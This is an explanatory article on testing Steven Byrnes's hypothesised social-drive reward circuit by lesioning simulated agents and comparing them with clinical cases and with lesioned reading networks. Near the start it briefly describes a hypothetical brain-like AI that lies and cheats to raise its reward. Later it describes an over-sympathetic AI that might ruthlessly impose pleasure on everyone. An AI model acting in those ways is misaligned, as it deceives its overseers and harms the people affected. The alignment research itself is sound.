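# Simulated lesions of artificial social-drive circuits as a test against clinical cases

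## What a simulated lesion is meant to test

A lesion is damage to a limited part of the brain, such as the dead tissue left by a stroke. Neurologists have long studied lesions to work out what the damaged part used to do. A simulated lesion applies this method to a computer model. A researcher deletes or distorts one component and records what the model can and can no longer do.

Some AI safety researchers are trying to describe the innate brain circuit that makes people care how others feel, and a simulated lesion could test such a description. One would write the circuit down precisely enough to program it, build it into an artificial agent that learns from experience, and damage one part. One would then compare the agent's failures with those of people whose social behaviour differs from the usual in known ways. People with psychopathy, people who have lost the amygdala, and people with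 Williams syndrome look suitable for this comparison. A good match would lend the theory some support. A poor match could mean that the theory is wrong, but the fault may instead lie in the simulation or in the guess about which part of the circuit the patients lack.

### Why anyone wants the circuit written down

The main reason comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute. He thinks somebody may one day build an AI that uses the algorithms of the human brain. Such a system would use reinforcement learning, which means it would learn by trial and error to get the highest numerical score it can. The code that computes the score is called the reward function. In an Atari game, for example, it might add a point for every brick the ball breaks, and the program would learn which moves raise the score. Byrnes thinks the counterpart in people makes food pleasant when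 they are hungry and makes pain bad.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes starts from a scenario in which programmers have a powerful brain-like AI in the laboratory. It pursues its reward with complete indifference to human welfare, and it lies and cheats when that increases its reward. The programmers know this, but nobody knows what to put in the reward function instead. Byrnes reasons that people have a reward function too, and are sometimes compassionate and helpful, so whatever produces this in people is a natural place to look.

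In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify, such as one that triggers alarm at anything that skitters like a spider. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts from random settings and learns within a lifetime. It is why a person also tenses up when told there is a spider behind them. Social drives are harder to explain than this reaction to spiders, because the genes cannot specify in advance which pattern of activity in an adult cortex will stand for a friend or an insult. Byrnes wants an explanation in "legible pseudocode", or steps plain enough to program, that also fits everyday behaviour, evolution and what neurons are known to do.

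Many AI researchers reject the premise about brain-like AI. Adam Marblestone, who wrote a sympathetic account of the theory in the magazine *Asterisk*, concedes that if large language models can reach general intelligence, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety. The question about people would remain even then.

Byrnes does not want a faithful copy of human drives, which include bloodlust and status-seeking and normally develop in a human body, in a human culture, at human speed. He would keep two of the rewards he attributes to people, those from a friend's pleasure and a friend's approval, and leave out two others, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights. Lesion studies would then matter to engineers as well as psychologists, because removing part of a working design is a deliberate lesion, and engineers would want to know beforehand what else would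 fail.

### What damage shows that health does not

Two agents that share food with a hungry partner can look the same to someone who only watches them share, even if they share for different reasons. In the first agent, the partner's hunger lowers the agent's own reward. The second has no such connection, but it has learned that a partner who eats today shares tomorrow. A simulated lesion that cuts the connection from the partner's hunger to the reward can distinguish them, because it stops the first agent from sharing and has no effect on the second.

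Byrnes already argues this way informally. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of his introductory series, he observes that the wish to be liked seems essentially absent in some psychopaths. He takes such variation as a sign that the drive is innate, because people differ a good deal in their innate sensitivity to pain or hunger, whereas practically everyone learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails. This inference is weak, since plenty of learned habits vary just as widely. A simulation would require specifying exactly which missing connection removes the wish to be liked while leaving intelligence intact.

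*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the hypothetical pair of agents. The experiment depends on the difference between cognitive and affective empathy. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another feels, as when a card player senses that a rival is nervous. Affective empathy is feeling something in response, as when someone winces at a stranger's burnt hand. In the simulation, one agent controls all the food and its partner has none. At each step, the agent either eats the food or gives it to the partner. Each has an energy level of High or Low. High drops to Low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and the run ends if either of them stays Low for ten steps in a row.

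The agent's reward is the fall in its "drive", a number that grows as the body moves away from a healthy state. In the version with affective empathy, the partner's drive enters the sum at half weight:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

With the paper's values, an animal's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and about 3.0 when it is Low. Feeding a hungry partner therefore earns half as much reward as eating when hungry, and none without the second term.

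Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the agent: one with no empathy, one that could observe the partner's energy (cognitive), one with the half-weight term but no view of the partner's energy (affective), and one with both (full). The first two rarely passed food, and their runs stayed short. The affective and full agents both kept the pair alive for long stretches, so both would look healthy if judged by survival alone. But the affective agent, which could not see when its partner was hungry, passed food very often, while the full agent passed it mostly when the partner was Low.

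This can be read as a small lesion study with the full agent as the healthy case, although Yoshida and Man do not present it that way. Without the half-weight term, the agent registers hunger but does nothing about it. An agent that has the term but lacks the view of the partner still helps, but wastefully. Each version learned from scratch in its own condition, so it would resemble someone born with a deficit, not someone who had a stroke in adulthood. Yoshida and Man compared their agents with one another, not with patients.

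Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, found the same split in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each; a lone defector gets 5 and the player who cooperated gets 0. Their agents score each action as

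(1 − λ) × own expected result + λ × partner's expected result

where λ runs from 0 (pure self-interest) to 1. When λ was 0, a module that learned to predict the partner did not materially increase cooperation. The payoffs show why. In a single round defection pays more whatever the partner does, so a better prediction gives a selfish agent no reason to change. If q is the predicted chance that the partner cooperates, cooperation scores higher only when λ exceeds (1 + q)/5, which lies between 0.2 and 0.4. (The simulated agents choose with some randomness and can plan further ahead, so their boundary is softer.) A large λ has its own cost: with a partner who does not return the concern, the more empathic agent gets exploited.

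Albarracin and colleagues treat empathic concern, the wish for another's good, as a third component of empathy, and they say that λ stands for this alone and not for shared feeling. The word "affective" needs similar caution when applied to Yoshida and Man's agent, because it refers to a term in a reward formula. A clinical comparison would have to test whether losing that term resembles what a patient has lost.

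### Reading a pattern of damage

An agent that still registers hunger but no longer helps others shows a dissociation, in which one ability fails while another survives. A single dissociation is ambiguous because the ability that failed may have been the harder one, and so the first to fail under any damage. A double dissociation addresses this problem by using two cases with opposite patterns, such as one patient who recognises faces but not voices and another who recognises voices but not faces.

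*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) reports a double dissociation in artificial agents. One change, labelled depression, penalizes the agent for every step forward. Another, labelled addiction, rewards it for staying on a "drug" tile. At the highest dose of the depression change, the share of forward moves fell from 0.73 to zero and the agent spent no time on the tile. At the highest dose of the addiction change, the agent spent 0.74 of its time on the tile and moved forward about as much as before. The depressed agent's absence from the tile is somewhat weak evidence of a dissociation, since an agent that never moves forward can hardly reach a drug tile. The addicted agent's continued movement is stronger evidence, because that agent could have stopped.

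A deficit profile allows a fuller comparison than two opposite cases do. It lists everything a patient or a damaged agent does worse, better or normally across a set of tests. For example, a person's profile might include correctly recognizing happy faces, failing to recognize frightened ones and having an ordinary vocabulary.

Behaviour that a lesion leaves intact can rule out a model as firmly as behaviour that it impairs. Bauman, Lavenex and colleagues operated on 24 rhesus monkeys at two weeks of age. Some lost the amygdala on both sides, others lost the hippocampus, a neighbouring region, and the rest had a sham operation, which repeats the surgery without the damage. The researchers then observed the monkeys with companions until the age of one year. Neither lesion altered the fundamentals of social development, and all the monkeys acquired the usual social repertoire of their species.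 A model whose social behaviour collapsed altogether after early damage to its "amygdala" would therefore fit these monkeys badly, even if the collapse closely resembled a disorder.

The human profiles differ enough to make the comparison demanding. Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, deceit and lack of remorse. People with it can often tell what others feel, so an agent meant to match this profile should keep cognitive empathy but lose affective empathy.

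The amygdala is a cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, and a few people have lost it on both sides. They tend to misjudge other people's fear in particular, but their sense of whether it is wrong to frighten someone can stay intact.

Williams syndrome results from the loss of about 21 genes on chromosome 7. It brings a strong drive to approach strangers, difficult relations with peers, and high anxiety about non-social things, according to *The social phenotype of Williams syndrome*. An agent that only became friendlier after a simulated lesion would match just some of these traits.

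### Has anyone run the whole test?

Apparently, no published experiment has put a complete candidate circuit for social drives into a learning agent, lesioned it and scored the agent against patients. A search in late 2026 found none, but it consisted of only a few queries to a preprint archive and the open web. It left out PubMed, the main index of medical papers, so it could have missed a study in a psychiatry journal.

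Parts of the experiment already exist, and Prasad's study has the most careful damage. It covers seven disorders, none of them social, and for each it fixes the main symptom measure before the runs begin and raises the dose in steps. It also has a control that clinical cases cannot provide. The "anxiety" change penalises the agent when a threat is in view, and with the penalty at full strength the agent avoided the risky route every time. When Prasad kept the size of the penalty but scrambled its connection to the threat, avoidance fell to between 0 and 20 per cent, so the penalty alone did not explain the avoidance.

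The same study shows how easily a match can become circular. Prasad reports that the first mechanism for compulsive checking made the agents check less. A second produced either no checking or endless checking, and a third, with rewards that shrink on each visit, produced a graded symptom. But once a researcher has revised a lesion until it produces the symptom, the match is no longer a test of the lesion. Prasad calls the disorders computational analogies and says that nobody has validated the labels against human or animal behaviour.

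*"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"* (Fu, 2026) has the opposite strengths. Fu had a language model play four eight-year-old boys in eight playground and classroom scenes, for a total of 1,920 runs, and real people responded to the same scenes in interviews. One of the boys, Bailey, is coldly aggressive. He reads others well but feels nothing for them, which is close to the profile one would want from a lesioned agent. But the written description given to the model specifies that Bailey has strong cognitive empathy and almost no affective empathy. It also includes an instruction to treat a harm as an accident unless there is solid proof of intent, and some of the scenes measure that same judgment. Because the behavior comes from this description and not from a failed component, the results can show at most that the model follows the description consistently.

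Other work either specifies a fault without comparing the results to patients, or starts from a diagnosis without specifying much of a fault. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) describes a society of language-model agents from which the researchers remove an "Empathy Core", the module that perceives emotion, to see how much it contributes to the relationships agents form. *Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a specific fault for psychopathy that could be programmed: signs of other people's happiness and distress fail to acquire value. An older attempt, *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior* (2020), altered how agents process reward, based on mental disorders, and had them play a social game. It reports agreement with many clinical findings, as well as complications from the social setting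 that it leaves for later work.

A volunteer project called aintelope took Byrnes's approach to the problem. In 2022 it set out to give simulated agents candidate instincts from a list of more than 60. Its early 2024 progress report describes hackathons, a simulated savanna and agents with several instincts at once, all groundwork for a healthy agent.

A simulated lesion needs a healthy agent to start from, and for Byrnes's theory that agent would need code that does not yet seem to exist. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, writes that its hypotheses about particular social instincts are not fully worked out, either as biology or as algorithms. The May 2026 version of Byrnes's account still has the word "sketch" in its title. Byrnes calls the division into two subsystems rock-solid, but says his confidence falls as the account goes on. A lesion would have to cut the specific circuits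 for compassion and spite, which he calls speculative and "oversimplified at best".

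## A candidate circuit and the ways to damage it

Byrnes proposes a "compassion / spite circuit" consisting of a few hypothetical groups of neurons, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that would turn another person's apparent pleasure or distress into reward or punishment for oneself. He has revised the account several times, and this description follows the version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he posted on 27 May 2026.

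The circuit has to work with learned thoughts that the genes could not label in advance, so it needs a way to detect when a thought is about another person and what that person seems to feel.

### From a face to a reward

Suppose that Zoe, a friend, walks into the room looking miserable. Innate detectors in the observer's brainstem react to her face, walk or voice. These detectors are crude, and Byrnes compares them to a spider detector that also reacts to centipedes and misses an odd-looking spider that sits still. He is confident that animals have detectors for members of their own species ("conspecifics"), because practically all animals have innate ways of mating, fighting, parenting or herding that they reserve for their own kind.

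The detectors set off what Byrnes now calls the social attention reflex, a quick, involuntary shift of attention like the one that follows a sudden noise. Until April 2026 he called it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, and "conspecific flag" is still a handy name for an on-or-off signal. He guesses that it sits somewhere in the hypothalamus, and he suggests looking for it by tracing where a face detector sends its output and studying each target in turn.

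People also care about friends who are not in the room, and Byrnes explains this with short-term predictors. These use current thoughts and perceptions to predict whether an innate reaction is about to occur, and they adjust when the prediction is wrong. The prediction can also set off the reaction, so after enough meetings, just thinking of Zoe can trigger it. Replying to a reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says this learning is gradual. If a spider jumps off one exercise bike, exercise bikes become a very weak sign of danger, perhaps too weak to notice. The sign becomes clear after five spiders on five bikes, and a run of harmless bikes presumably erases it. He calls both the detectors and the predictors rock-solid in his own mind.

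The harder step is reading Zoe's misery. For this, Byrnes relies on a special predictor that he calls an "interoceptive concept finder". Interoception is the sense of one's own body, including pain, warmth and a racing heart. The predictor learns which of a person's concepts for such feelings go with, say, actual displeasure. It learns only while the person is attending to their own body. When the hero of a novel is in a rage, the reader is mildly annoyed at most. If the predictor kept learning during the scene, it would connect the idea of rage with a fairly calm body. So it stops learning at such moments but still produces output.

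When Zoe comes in, the reflex briefly withdraws the observer's attention from their own body. Their concepts for feelings no longer have to match their own state, so they come to fit the rest of the current thought, which is about Zoe. Years of noticing one's own smiles have linked smiling with pleasure, and that link now leads from the outward sign to the feeling. Similarly, Zoe's slumped shoulders activate the concept of misery. The predictor responds as it would to the observer's own misery, and a gate that opens only while the reflex is active passes the result on as Zoe's feeling, all within a fraction of a second.

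Byrnes feels "pretty good" about this part, though not certain. In his account, the observer doesn't need to take Zoe's point of view, because an association between Zoe and misery is enough. The mechanism conveys only feelings. The hypothalamus has signals for displeasure and goosebumps but none for saxophones, so if Zoe is looking at a saxophone, it can't use that fact.

A reader objected that "she's happy" and "I'm happy" may resemble each other as thoughts while neither resembles being happy. Byrnes answered that the thoughts only need to overlap, as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" do. The reader also wondered why people don't talk themselves into believing that their friends are happy to get the reward. Byrnes replied that a person who knows Sally is unhappy basically cannot think otherwise, at least not directly. He thinks that wishing to believe Sally is happy doesn't overlap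 in the right way with believing it, but he declined to explain why, because the explanation involves brain algorithms he does not want to discuss in public. A programmer would have to work out this part of the circuit without his explanation.

Two further signals determine how Zoe's misery motivates the observer. The friend-enemy parameter sets the direction. When it is positive, the observer feels bad about her misery and good about her pleasure. When it is negative, the reverse holds, and an extremely negative value triggers physical attack. Byrnes leaves the calculation of this parameter to other circuits, but suggests that someone who brings good things, such as food to a hungry person, drifts towards "friend". Phasic arousal, a brief jump in the observer's alertness, sets the strength. A neighbour and a boss may both count as friends, but a frown from the boss has more effect because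 more is at stake. Byrnes calls this last part of the circuit speculative.

The same wiring would also produce the wish to be liked. The reflex fires most when somebody looks at the observer or says "hey", and at those moments that person is usually thinking about the observer. A reward for Zoe feeling good then becomes, in practice, a reward for Zoe feeling good about the observer. Any damage to the circuit should therefore affect both compassion and the desire for approval, though not always equally. Byrnes imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to a distant voice but reliably reacts to eye contact. She would have a relatively strong wish to be liked and relatively little compassion. He guesses that people with low arousal in general lean the same way, but he has not checked and does not consider it a strong prediction.

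### One friend in distress

Byrnes draws the circuit as a set of diagrams and gives no equation. For a numerical example, its last stretch can be written as

social reward = C × A × F × P

where C is the conspecific flag (0 or 1), A is phasic arousal (0 to 1), F is the friend-enemy value (−1 to 1), and P is the other's perceived feeling (−1 for misery, 1 for delight). The formula is this reference's simplification. Among other things, it leaves out Byrnes's suggestion that very high arousal can feel bad by itself, as when someone is overwhelmed.

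Suppose an agent with C = 1, A = 1 and F = 0.5 is beside a friend in considerable distress, P = −0.8. Its social reward is 1 × 1 × 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.4. If the agent ends the distress, P and the reward both rise to 0, a gain of 0.4. It will therefore help if the act of helping subtracts 0.2 from its reward. The table changes one value at a time.

| Condition | C | A | F | P | Social reward | Helps at a cost of 0.2? |
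|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact agent, friend | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | Yes |
| Weak arousal | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.12 | No |
| Other seen as enemy | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | +0.40 | No |
| No conspecific flag | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 | No |
| No arousal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 | No |

When arousal is weak, the friend's distress is still bad for the agent, but the agent gains only 0.12 by relieving it and loses more than that by helping. When F is negative, the agent gains from the distress and would lose by ending it.

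Gradual damage to arousal produces a sudden change in behaviour. Relief is worth 0.4 × A and helping carries a penalty of 0.2, so the agent helps as long as A is above 0.5 and stops below that. Lowering A from 1 to 0.55 has no visible effect, but lowering it to 0.45 ends the helping altogether. The threshold depends on the penalty, and with a penalty of 0.1 it would be A = 0.25. An experimenter who tested only one penalty might report that a faculty had vanished when it had weakened by half. Raising the penalty until the agent refuses is a better test, because the highest penalty it will accept falls in proportion to A.

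Even a full set of measurements of what each agent will give up would not distinguish the agent without the flag from the agent without arousal, since neither will give up anything. Two further tests would. When a person comes in, the agent without arousal should still turn its attention to them, while the agent without the flag should lack this social reflex. A sudden bang should startle the agent without the flag but not the agent without arousal. The bang is useful only if the damage affects arousal in general. Byrnes finds it more elegant to suppose that arousal amplifies everything good or bad, social or not, but he allows that its role here could be special. If the lesion cut only the connection from arousal to the social circuit, the bang would startle both agents, and the experimenter would have to rely on whether each agent attends to the person.

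Weak arousal and weak friendship can also look alike. A friend's relief is worth 0.12 to the agent with A = 0.3 and F = 0.5, and also with A = 1 and F = 0.15. The agent's response to an enemy distinguishes the two lesions. If arousal has dropped to 0.3, the agent's pleasure in the misery of an enemy with F = −0.5 drops from 0.4 to 0.12. If instead the lesion has lowered F by 0.35 for everybody, the enemy's F falls to −0.85 and the pleasure rises to 0.68. A test that included only friends would miss this difference between indifference and hostility.

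So far the agent could only help or do nothing. Suppose it can also look away, with a penalty of 0.05. Looking away sets C to 0 and removes the whole −0.4, for a net gain of 0.35. Helping gains only 0.2, so the intact agent now looks away instead of helping its friend. In *Social drives 1*, a follow-up essay from November 2025, Byrnes observes that sympathy likewise rewards people for ignoring suffering as well as for relieving it. He lists five ways the reward can fail to arrive in a healthy brain. A person may not think about the sufferer at all, or may see them as a kind of automaton, see them as an enemy, find them unimportant, or wrongly believe they are doing fine. In the formula, the first two affect C and the others affect F, A and P.

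An intact agent can therefore imitate every lesion in the table, and it has a motive to do so. Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that people enjoy picturing themselves as compassionate, since others would admire it. He adds that anxiety can hold attention on a problem against a person's wishes, and that love and a general interest in people may play a part. A simulation containing only the formula would lack all of these, so it would have to prevent the agent from looking away or record where it looks. An agent with A = 0.1 would not look away, because the distress makes it only 0.04 worse off. Its steady gaze would distinguish it from an intact agent that had learned to look away.

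### Seven kinds of damage

Setting a value to zero is only one way to break the circuit. The effects in the next table follow from the formula and Byrnes's description of the predictors, but nobody has measured them in a working version of the circuit.

| Operation | Example | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Set C to 0 | Others' feelings bring neither reward nor punishment |
| Gain change | Multiply A by 0.3 | The agent helps only when help is cheap |
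| Added noise | Add a random error to P | It misses real distress and reacts to imaginary distress |
| Sign flip | Replace F with −F | It enjoys friends' distress and suffers with its enemies |
| Clamping | Hold F at 0.5 | It treats everyone as a friend, whatever they do |
| Damage to a predictor | Cut the link from the thought of a person to the flag | It responds to people in view but not to absent ones |
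| Damage to a learning rate | Let the concept finder learn at all times | It gradually loses its reading of others' feelings |

Noise and reduced gain both make the agent overlook some friends in distress, but only noise also makes it help friends who are content. With A = 1 and F = 0.5, the agent helps whenever it perceives distress greater than 0.4. If the error in P is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, the agent will overlook a friend whose true distress is 0.8 about 16 per cent of the time, and will help a friend with no distress equally often. Yoshida and Man's agent that could not see its partner's hunger also gave unneeded help, passing food far too often.

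Flipping the sign of F is easy to program but less plausible as an injury. Byrnes expects "friend" and "enemy" to be two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as he says the hunger and fullness neurons in the hypothalamus do. Destroying the enemy group would leave compassion for friends and indifference to enemies, and destroying the friend group would leave only spite. Neither lesion would swap friends and enemies. For a comparison with patients, setting either the positive or the negative values of F to zero would make more sense than reversing its sign.

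Damaging the concept finder tests the theory's most distinctive claim, that people read others' feelings with a device that learned from their own. Rats will free a trapped companion if they are friendly with it, but Byrnes concedes that this does not require his circuit. A simpler explanation would be that rats make a particular squeak when happy and other rats find that squeak rewarding in itself. A commenter proposed a similarly simple explanation for people, innate reactions to tiny facial expressions, but Byrnes doubts it because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. A lesion could help decide between these designs, because damage to the concept finder should stop an agent from helping if it learns about distress through its own feelings, but not if it responds innately to squeaks.

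Byrnes thinks the brain has at least two predictors for arousal. One works from sights and sounds, and he guesses that it is in the amygdala. The other is the concept finder, perhaps in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, though he says he really does not know. An agent that lost only the concept finder could still grow tense when its tyrannical boss approached, without picking up that the boss was tense too.

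The last row of the table describes slower damage, which a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose the predictor multiplies the active feeling-concept by a weight w, and adjusts w to match the agent's own bodily state. When the agent itself is in distress, concept and body agree, and w moves towards 1. When it thinks about someone else's distress, its own body may be calm, and if learning continues then, w moves towards 0. If the two kinds of occasion are equally common, w settles around 0.5. The agent then perceives a friend's distress of −0.8 as −0.4, relief is worth only 0.2, and the agent is on the verge of no longer helping at a cost of 0.2. If three quarters of the occasions concern other people, w settles near 0.25 and relief is worth 0.1, so the agent feels less for others the more it thinks about them. The real decline might be milder, because imagining another's distress often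 produces a little of one's own.

### Damage before and after learning

The same cut can have different effects at different ages, because much of what the circuit does ends up stored elsewhere. Suppose the agent has learned from long experience that helping is worth 0.4, and then loses all arousal. Helping now brings no relief, but the agent has yet to find that out. Let it correct its estimate by a tenth of the error each time:

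new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward received − old value)

The estimate falls with each unrewarded act of help, from 0.4 to 0.36 and then 0.324, reaching 0.21 after the sixth act and 0.19 after the seventh. At a cost of 0.2, the damaged agent helps seven more times and then stops. An agent with the same damage from the start never acquires the habit. An experimenter who tested both on the day after the lesion would see the agent damaged later behave like a healthy one, and might conclude that arousal has nothing to do with helping.

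Byrnes's account implies a decline of this sort. He holds in *Social drives 1* that a learned desire lasts only while it predicts reward, and that the brain promptly unlearns it otherwise. By contrast, he says in his replies to readers that the brain builds its knowledge of the world by predicting what will happen, not by choosing the beliefs that feel best, so a person cannot discard an idea because it has become unpleasant or useless. An agent injured late should therefore still understand that its friend is in pain after it has stopped caring. If it had lacked the conspecific flag from the beginning, it might also understand less, because it would have paid less attention to people while learning about them.

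Predictors also delay the effect of a lesion. If an adult agent loses its face and voice detectors, the predictor that learned from them can still trigger the reflex at the thought of Zoe. In an agent that never had the detectors, the predictor had nothing to learn from. How long the reflex lasts in the adult depends on when the predictor can be corrected. Byrnes leaves the timing of learning as a design choice, so a programmer would have to set it before running the lesion and should report results for several settings.

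One commenter thought the theory predicted that a person who saw no human face for months, even in pictures, would lose the connection between others' pain and their own. Byrnes disagreed. He replied that the concepts might drift much more slowly, and he thinks they stay basically stable after early childhood, since adults can still make sense of memories from decades ago. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because rapid loss and no loss at all would both be compatible with it until somebody specifies how fast the concepts drift.

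These delays complicate any comparison with patients. The experimenter should lesion the circuit before training to model a condition present from birth, and after training to model an adult injury. In the second case, the experimenter should then test the agent repeatedly, because the results may change over time. This simple circuit cannot address how the brain might reorganise itself around an early injury.

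### Taking out spite on purpose

Byrnes would like to leave spite out of an AI, which would amount to deliberately lesioning this circuit. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers keeping the friend-enemy value always positive, which means clamping F in the terms used above. His answer to whether this is a good idea is "Maybe!" He thinks sympathy for victims, together with ordinary planning, would give an agent without spite enough reason to stop bullies.

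He does worry about how the agent reads other people's feelings. The concept finder learns from the agent's own emotions. If a designer leaves out a major emotion, the agent has no examples of its own and may misread that emotion in others. An agent incapable of spite could fail to recognise a spiteful person, a serious weakness in a machine meant to protect people from one another. The formula does not show this danger, because P stands only for pleasure and displeasure, and an agent with F clamped would still feel both. To expose it, a simulation would need separate signals for emotions such as anger and spite.

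Byrnes mentions two compromises: keeping spite at a very low level, or allowing it only for a time during training. The second amounts to a late lesion, which a simulation could compare with an early one. Researchers would clamp F from the start in one group of agents, and in another group only after the agents had learned to recognize spite in themselves and others. Both groups would then meet a partner who harms them for pleasure rather than gain. If Byrnes's worry is right, the agents clamped early should be worse at predicting this partner's next action. If the two groups do equally well, designers could leave spite out from the beginning.

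Byrnes would change other parts besides spite. His gut feeling is that the detectors should respond to people but not to animals, although human detectors seem to respond to charming animals too. He assumes that most people want animals treated well when it requires no sacrifice from them, so an agent that cared about people would make sure animals were treated well. He also wonders how strong sympathy should be. An agent with unlimited sympathy would pursue other people's pleasure ruthlessly, perhaps by strapping everyone to a table on a heroin drip, while an agent with hardly any would behave as if it had none. There should be a workable range in between, but he does not know where it lies. Since a modest change in gain can switch helping on or off, finding the range by trial and error could produce unexpected and unwelcome behavior.

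Alternatively, designers could have the machine learn concepts of people's feelings by watching many videos of them, rather than learn from its own emotions. Programmers could then locate these concepts and label them by hand. Byrnes currently leans towards this approach, but it would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions that nobody has. Programmers would also have to decide when to stop updating the machine's reactions from new labels. If they keep updating them, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers intended. If they stop, the old labels will gradually lose their meaning as the machine's understanding of the world changes.

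## Damaged reading networks and their match to patients

Nobody has yet damaged a working version of Byrnes's circuit, but researchers have been damaging simulated reading systems since the 1980s and comparing the results with patients. Reading suits this method because a misread word is a specific error that a model either reproduces or does not. Someone with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, may read RIVER as "ocean", a semantic error, since the words are related in meaning. The same person may read SCANDAL as "sandals", a visual error. Nearly all known patients who make semantic errors also make visual ones. This is puzzling if reading handles a word's appearance in one stage and its meaning in a later one, because the two kinds of error would then seem to require damage in two places.

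### One injury, two kinds of error

In 1991, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice showed that damaging a network in one place could be enough to produce the reading errors seen in deep dyslexia. *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes Hinton and Shallice's model and then varies it to see which of its features mattered. The network is made of simple units with activity levels between 0 and 1, and each unit's activity depends on the units that connect to it. Twenty-eight units stand for letters in particular positions. They connect to 40 intermediate units, which connect to 68 units for features of meaning, such as "brown", "has legs" or "found on farms". Another 60 "clean-up" units receive signals from the meaning units and send signals back.

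Hinton and Shallice trained the network on 40 short words, eight each for indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. A learning procedure adjusted the connection strengths until every spelling produced the right features, which took about 1,000 passes through the list.

The clean-up units help the network separate words that look alike but differ in meaning, such as CAT and COT. This is difficult because networks tend to respond to similar inputs with similar outputs. The letters first produce a rough version of the meaning, and the clean-up loop then pulls it towards the nearest familiar one, much as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Modellers call this resting point an attractor. CAT and COT can start close together as long as they start in different bowls. Damage to the loop changes the shapes of the bowls, so the starting point for CAT may end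 up in the bowl for COT. Damage to the part of the network that handles meaning can therefore cause a visual error, such as reading CAT as COT.

Hinton and Shallice lesioned the network by removing random units or connections, or by adding noise to the connection strengths. They counted a response only if the meaning the network produced closely matched one word and matched no other word nearly as well. Otherwise they recorded an omission, as if a patient had said nothing. Almost every type of lesion produced visual, semantic and mixed errors at rates above chance.

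Plaut and Shallice rebuilt the network and obtained the mixture of errors below. The figures are percentages of all wrong words, for lesions that left 15 to 85 per cent of responses correct.

| Damaged connections | Visual | Visual and semantic | Semantic | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter units to intermediate units | 30.3 | 36.5 | 24.6 | 8.5 |
| Intermediate units to meaning units | 8.1 | 46.5 | 41.9 | 3.5 |
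| Clean-up units to meaning units | 6.1 | 61.2 | 32.7 | 0 |
| None (words chosen at random) | 29.9 | 6.2 | 11.8 | 52.2 |

The last row is essential because any two words that shared a letter counted as visually similar, so even random guessing yields many "visual errors", about 0.6 for every unrelated error. Damage next to the letter units yielded 3.6 visual errors for every unrelated one, and damage just before the meaning units yielded 2.3. A social simulation also needs a random baseline. An agent that acts at random will leave some friends in distress, so a lesioned agent's failures are weak evidence unless their pattern differs from the random agent's.

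The damaged networks match patients much less well on the number of errors. Among seven patients, the share of reading failures in which the patient said a wrong word ranged from 25 to 95 per cent, with a median of 59 per cent. Of the 19 combinations of network and lesion for which Plaut and Shallice made this comparison, only one exceeded 30 per cent and three others exceeded 10 per cent. The damaged networks usually gave no response. Plaut and Shallice attribute the gap to factors outside the theory, such as the rule for accepting a response and the tiny vocabulary. That is plausible, but it means that the theory is credited with matching the pattern of errors and excused for not matching their number. This exception would be more convincing if the modellers had stated it before running the lesions.

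A damaged network could also retain some knowledge of a word it failed to read. After Hinton and Shallice removed all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network read 40 per cent of the words. When it gave no response, the meaning it had reached was still nearest to the correct category 91.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Similarly, a test that recorded only whether an agent helped its friend could miss an agent that still registered the friend's distress but did not help.

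### Changing the network

A match found in one network might depend on an incidental feature of its design, so Plaut and Shallice built five more and trained them on slightly blurred spellings. One had no separate clean-up units, so its intermediate units also did the clean-up. Another did its clean-up before the meaning stage. A third had far fewer units but connected them completely. Damage to all five produced the same mixture of error types, except at a few sites where it caused hardly any errors. The mixture also appeared with a different learning procedure, with a new list of words, and when a second network was added to turn meanings into speech sounds.

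The ratio of visual to semantic errors depended on where the damage was, differing between sites within a single network by a factor of three to ten. Patients vary even more. Patient PW made about four times as many semantic errors as visual ones, while patient KF made about fifteen times as many visual errors as semantic ones.

A second test helped to locate the damage. When one network misread a word, the meaning it reached was still closest to that of the right word in 46.1 per cent of cases if the damage was before the meaning stage, and in 81.2 per cent if the damage was within that stage. Some patients likewise understand written words that they cannot read aloud, while others do not.

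Two findings were less general. Hinton and Shallice had found that errors that are both visual and semantic, such as reading SHIRT as "skirt", occurred more often than chance would predict. In the networks trained on blurred spellings, this held only where the intermediate units helped to form the attractors. Also, when Hinton and Shallice cut connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, their network still read 75 per cent of the food words but no more than 34 per cent of any other category. A second copy, trained from different random starting connection strengths, showed no such effect. With only the first copy, they might have reported a lesion that spares knowledge of food. An experimenter working with a social agent should therefore train several copies before damaging any of them.

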